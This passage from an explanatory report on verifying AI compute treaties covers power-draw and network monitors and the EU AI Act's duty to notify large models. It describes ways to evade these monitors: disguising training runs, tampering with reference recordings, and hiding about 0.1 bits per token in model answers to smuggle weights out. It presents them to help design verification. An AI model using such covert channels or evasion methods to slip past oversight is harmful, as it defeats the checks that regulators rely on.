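The figure fell to 5.9 percent when the inspector had much more access, including the ability to re-run the declared work at a known clock speed and voltage. This is a percentage of full capacity, whereas the 5 percent in the example was a share of the declared work. The hypothetical cluster's full capacity over 90 days is 7.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. If the A100 result carried over to H100s, 5.9 percent of that would be 4.6 × 10²⁴, or about 15 percent of the declared work. Even the best case would therefore leave enough capacity for a run more than four times the threshold of the proposed ban, though not for one above the EU threshold.

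Inspectors can learn more from how a chip's power draw fluctuates than from its total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current during declared work. A program that had learned only from these recordings flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. Run continuously, the program caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

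The program depends on untampered reference recordings. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero, without causing any alarms during declared work. A test with ordinary, undisguised training did not expose the tampering, because the program still flagged that kind of training. Inspectors would therefore have to be sure what the chip was doing while they made the recordings.

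A meter on a large data centre's main power supply would be more practical than a probe on every chip. Training alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, which gives the power draw a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected this rhythm in at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. The best disguise they found, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs over a full day. In small-scale trials, the disguise also raised the computation needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent. All these detection rates come from simulated power data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

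Network monitors address a different weakness, which is that a model is easy to copy out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that sits on every cable leaving a data centre and sends inspectors a hash of all the traffic. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data for analysis in a secure facility. The device is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving unnoticed, though it would not stop the run itself.

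The main remaining leak is through the answers that models send to customers. If inspectors have to tolerate small rounding differences, an operator can hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token (a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could then smuggle out 40 megabits a second, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in under three days. Requiring answers to match bit for bit could largely close this channel. The design still needs testing on real equipment, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

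In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari rated 20 monitoring and enforcement methods by readiness. Cloud companies' billing records and rough power readings were already usable. Counters built into chips still needed research and were estimated to take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Ansari concluded that the methods most needed for a treaty are the least mature. Experiments published since are encouraging for power sensors, but none tested a whole working data centre against an operator trying to cheat.

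### The EU's duty to notify large models

The European Union already has a declaration system for large models. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This places the model in the Act's systemic-risk category, which brings extra duties such as assessing those risks and reporting serious incidents.

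Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The notice must include the information showing that the condition is met. Developers book computing power well in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The Commission must publish a list of the models in this category.

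If a developer leaves a model out, the Commission has to rely on other sources. A panel of independent experts can alert it, companies that build products on the model can complain, and EU law protects employees who report a breach. The Commission can then place the model in the category itself. However, Ansari points out that the system relies on figures that developers report, with no independent technical check that they are accurate or cover every relevant run. This may be good enough for a popular chatbot, since outsiders can see that it exists and estimate how it was trained, but it is much weaker for a model that outsiders have never seen.

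The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. The rules on fines did not take effect then, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), but they have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model with access to its source code if necessary, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give developers a strong reason to report a model that the Commission might hear about anyway, but include nothing like compute accounting to reveal models it would not otherwise hear about.

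Some omissions may also be legal. The Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and leading developers already use models they have not released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines whether the law covers such models. The article that sets the Act's scope mentions putting AI systems into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. If this wording excludes internal models, the Act would apply to a company's weaker internal AI systems but not to its most capable models.

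The Act's preamble suggests a narrower exemption, for purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's products might not qualify. Until regulators or courts settle the question, the Commission's list could be legally complete and still omit the most capable model in Europe. Cankaya's example rules would avoid this by requiring approval before any use of a model, including internal use.

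### Relying less on the list

Employees are probably the best source of information about a model missing from a declaration. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people. They propose that developers regularly send relevant staff to an office secured by the inspectors, with visits of equal length so that nobody can tell who has reported something. Staff could also use a closely supervised computer to read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. Someone who had helped train an undeclared model could then notice that it was missing, even if they hadn't known the company was hiding it. A developer could reduce the risk of being caught this way by dividing up the secret work.

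Another approach accepts that copies will exist and controls the chips that run them. Scher and colleagues' 16-chip limit would do this outside monitored sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines whether a cheat could link many clusters, each below this limit, over the internet. To make that harder, MIRI added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory per cluster. In its simulations, this second limit nearly doubles the cost of such a secret training run and requires five times as many sites.

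The new limit does much less to stop people from using a copied model. A single unmonitored cluster of the permitted size, with 1,280 gigabytes of memory, could hold the weights of a one-terabyte model and could probably run it. The chip limit would restrict the scale of that use but would not reveal the copy. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest strong security to keep the weights inside monitored data centres. They would also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that a group could send out text but could not exchange data fast enough to join a large training run.

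The most direct way to avoid the problem is to regulate computation instead of models. Under Scher and colleagues' ban, inspectors would need to know only that nobody is training a new model above the limit, not how many models a country has. But the ban would come too late for existing models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, both above the limit, and anyone can download their weights.

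Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research, because better training methods would produce more capable models within the same limit. Inspectors would have to check compliance largely through interviews and whistleblowers. Cankaya objects that totals of computation are little help in verifying rules on how people may use a model. To enforce those rules, inspectors would need evidence of each job, and they would have none for a copy running on chips they do not monitor.
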